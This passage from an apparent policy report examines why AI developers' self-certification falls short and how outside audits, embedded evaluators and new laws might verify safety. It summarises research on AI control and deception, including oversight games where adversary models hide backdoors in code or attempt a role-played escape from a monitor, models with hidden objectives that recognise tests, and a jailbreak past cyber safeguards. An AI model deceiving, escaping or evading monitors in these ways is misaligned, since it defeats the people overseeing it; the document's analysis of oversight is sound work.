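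This selection could bias the record in either direction. Serious failures may be overrepresented, because companies have little choice but to disclose an incident once a victim has noticed it. Most ordinary, correct assessments are also missing from the record, since they rarely attract attention when, as is usual, nothing happens afterward. But failures that nobody has noticed are missing too, which would make the record look better than it should.

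There is also no comparison group. Nobody has taken a large number of releases, had outsiders review a random half, and counted how often each half's safety assessments later proved wrong. Suppose developers' assessments are wrong for 10% of releases and outside review would cut this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a study would need about 430 releases in each group, far more than the leading developers produce in a year.

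## What outside verification must supply, and the arrangements for it

Showing that self-certification has limits does not show that outside verification would do better. The argument from one to the other has four premises:

1. A system cannot establish some true claims about itself.
2. Someone needs to know whether some of those claims are true.
3. An outsider can establish them, or can at least catch mistakes that the system misses.
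4. The outside check is worth its cost.

The logical theorems support the first premise, but their hard cases are mostly contrived programs that nobody needs to judge. The experiments come closer to real needs. Small models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images, and a doctor would want to know which answers those were. Some outputs, such as a birthday message, aren't worth the cost of an audit. The premise about outsiders is the weakest. It holds only if the outsider has something the system lacks, since an outside program can't settle an undecidable question either, and a second model with the same blind spots will approve the same mistakes.

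### What an outsider can add

Ground-truth labels are the most direct addition. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning often made it worse, and in which apparent improvements depended on outside feedback. But labels don't always require an outside organisation. A developer whose model forecasts next month's sales can wait a month and compare the forecasts with actual sales. An outside organisation matters when it holds records that the developer doesn't, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in.

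An outsider may also make different errors. If a developer's tests and an outsider's tests each miss 10% of dangerous models, 1% of those models pass both if the errors are independent, and 10% if the errors are the same. If the outsider is a model without labels, the share is probably between these figures, because models often share errors. A developer can also get some variety in errors by using several methods of its own, as Spivack's diversity theorem allows.

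Differences between the developer's and the verifier's interests matter most when the evidence is ambiguous or someone has to choose what to test. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much a survey of 16 employees could show.

Finally, an outsider may have authority to act on what it finds. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where the outsider had none. Experts at AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't test the final version properly. AISI had the skill and independence to find the fault, but no power to insist on a retest before release.

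### Checking the checkers

Outside verifiers make mistakes, so someone has to check their work too. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Verification may also be getting harder. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Testing several interacting agents instead of one model introduces more sources of variation.

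Adding checkers can reduce error if someone measures how good they are, but it never produces certainty. To measure an auditor, researchers can train a hidden objective into a model and see whether the auditor finds it. An auditor who finds all of 20 planted objectives probably misses fewer than 15% of objectives like them, by the 3/n rule. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data.

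*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could catch careless or dishonest auditors, but it would not help if the whole profession used the same inadequate test.

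### Overseers weaker than the system

An outsider may be less capable than the system it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an adversary. They rated each model on the Elo scale that chess players use, once as an overseer and once as an adversary. If these ratings are E_G for the overseer and E_H for the adversary, the overseer wins with probability

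1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat until it could play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. They then fitted lines to four oversight games and calculated how often an overseer would succeed against an adversary 400 points above it in general ability:

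| Game | The overseer's task | Calculated success | Side that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the killer among them | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% | Adversary |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Overseer |

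The result for Debate is hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. It is much higher than the results for the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

These percentages already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an adversary of equal general ability. An overseer that is 800 points weaker in general ability is then 200 points behind in the game and succeeds 24% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that every overseer succeeds rises to 68%, but with eight it falls to 65%, because each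 extra step is another chance to fail. Without the initial advantage, adding intermediate steps only lowers the chance of success.

The calculated success rates generally fall as the gap in ability widens. But in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than adversaries did, so oversight in those games should get easier if both sides improve while the gap stays the same, at least until the ratings level off. Greater capability is therefore a problem mainly when the overseer falls further behind. Backdoor Code was the exception because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor, though they were no better at hiding it once they had.

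The games are a rough guide to real oversight because Engels and colleagues told the adversaries to deceive, many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and Wargames tested only whether a third model judged a fictional escape successful. The overseers also had few of the advantages an outsider might bring, such as server logs or interactive proofs.

An unreliable model can also help a weaker judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or people working without it. However, the assistant wasn't trying to mislead them.

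*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making an agent act cautiously with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. The resulting protocol has formal guarantees for agents already in use. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the past ones, and somebody must know how the past cases turned out, so the overseer still needs labels.

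### Cheaper checking with stronger AI

Better AI might also make outside verification easier. A more capable model can write proofs for a fixed checker and read more records than any team of people. But a reviewer who relies on a model's reading has to check it. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, publicly complained afterward about the AI agents that had helped with the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him as saying that their outputs were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

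Suppose a model reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 50 for a person to examine. This would save 95% of the reading, but the person also needs to sample the other 950 to find out what the model missed. If 60 randomly chosen transcripts are clean, up to about 5% of the 950, or nearly 50 transcripts, could still contain misconduct. With the sample included, the person reads 110 transcripts, which still saves 89% of the reading.

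Liu and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by reusing human judgements. Their "Knowledge Objects" are records that set out a piece of an AI system's reasoning, such as a rule for when to flag a security risk in code, along with its evidence and limits. Once an engineer approves the rule, others don't need to check it again. If the check costs $50 and 100 people rely on it, the cost is 50 cents each. The saving is real only if the system uses the rule, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations often don't reflect how they reached their answers.

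### What behavioural tests cannot support

Governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will remain under human control. Seth and Sankarapu argue that developers mostly offer behavioural tests, which can't establish such claims. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as one that has no such objective. They accept behavioural tests as evidence of bias and robustness, and as evidence that a model has an ability.

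Passing a test can't prove that a model has no hidden objective, but it may still be useful evidence. Suppose an honest model always passes, while a model with a hidden objective passes only 20% of the time because it often fails to recognise the test. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is honest by five. If the model with a hidden objective recognises every test and always passes, a pass is not evidence of honesty. The value of behavioural evidence therefore depends on how well models can recognise tests.

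Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access a rule depends on and the access outside verifiers can get. They examined seven main laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that none fully matched the access verifiers can get. They acknowledge that some of these ratings are debatable, and they checked only 4 of the 21 instruments in their full list against the legal text.

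They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
- an experiment that identifies parts of the model without which refusals become much rarer;
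- a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training and not before.

An outside verifier would try to reproduce these results inside secure hardware, so the developer would not have to hand over its weights. The verifier would have a fixed computing budget, such as one day on one high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results.

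The trial would not rely on any one technique, but it doesn't address the claims that motivate the paper. It covers only claims that a verifier can test on a set of examples, such as a claim that a model refuses to help with weapons. "This model has no hidden objective" would be out of scope unless someone turned it into a testable claim. The method is also feasible today mainly for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the authors regard applying the full method to frontier models as aspirational.

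A probe can also produce many false alarms when deception is rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 10 responses in 100,000 are deceptive, such a probe will catch nine or ten of them and flag about 1,000 honest ones. It could help investigators decide where to look, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of deception.

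### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for comparing audits. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by how much the auditors see and how much they take on trust:

| Level | Typical length | Basis for the conclusion | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, with limited private information | Hidden abilities, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
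| AAL-2 | Months | Repeated internal tests, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring and freedom to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Verified hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

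They describe AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. They think that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they are unsure of both dates. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would help with systems that developers keep retraining.

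Higher levels supply more ground-truth labels because auditors see more original records. Higher levels also impose stricter conflict-of-interest rules. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. The scale protects much better against a dishonest company than against a dishonest model. An AAL-3 audit might confirm that a developer ran every test it described, but still not reveal whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at that level. Nobody has measured how often audits at any of these levels reach the wrong conclusion.

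### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". These pledges went well beyond earlier outside testing, because evaluators would see how a company trained its models and could talk to the staff who trained them.

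Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. In October, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR employee-level access.

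OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
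- Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Outside evaluators have little time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. At 250 words a minute, six people reading full time for four months could get through about 80 transcripts of a million tokens each. If those were a random sample and none contained misconduct, up to about 4% of the remaining transcripts still could. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team that size can still investigate particular claims if it can choose where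 to look.

OpenAI's terms restrict that choice. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

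An assessor's findings may also reach the public incomplete. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a test, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms usefully protect Apollo's right to say what it couldn't check, but readers might still not learn about the skipped test.

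Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it does not seek approval of whole reports. Its published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also keeps users unaware of the flaw.

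Employees may hesitate to speak even to approved evaluators. Before signing the November agreements, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees could reasonably conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

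### The accord and the laws

The embedded evaluators depend on the companies' consent, but some of the other arrangements have legal force. They differ in which of the four additions they secure:

| Arrangement | Ground-truth labels | Different errors | Different interests | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Likely, given employee-level access | Likely | Clearer for METR than for Accenture | Mainly publication |
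| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Only within each agreed task | Likely | Partly, since OpenAI approves staff contacts | Mainly publication, with redactions |
| White House accord | Not secured | Possible, through an outside evaluator | Not secured | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on auditors' access | Likely | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Legal basis for annual audits |
| California SB 813 | Depends on the certifying body | Likely | Depends on who pays | State approval of certifying bodies |
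| California AB 1405 | Not secured | Not secured | Indirectly, by exposing misconduct | Over auditors, not developers |
| European Commission's powers | Can demand access | Can appoint independent experts | Yes | Fines and restrictions on models |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour. According to NPR, they also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting this commitment. A company could probably satisfy the accord with a much narrower review than OpenAI's, because the promise to use an outside evaluator doesn't specify what that evaluator may see.

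Annual audits would begin in 2028 under Illinois's SB 315. A fixed schedule would stop companies from seeking review only when they expected a good result, although a model could change many times between audits. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, which would give them a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

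California has already backed away once from requiring outside review. Seth and Sankarapu point out that SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside parties to judge whether models were safe. Its successor, SB-53, also addresses catastrophic risks but relies mainly on disclosure by developers.

The European Commission has the broadest powers of these bodies. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access that includes source code. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine companies that don't comply. The Commission could therefore supply all four additions if it has enough skilled staff and uses these powers. Seth and Sankarapu based their ratings on the access that companies voluntarily gave evaluators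 in 2024 and 2025, so using the new powers could narrow the audit gap they describe.

Courts can also act on a finding, though usually after the damage is done. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not show a voluntary assessor, and those records might provide the labels that earlier reviews lacked.
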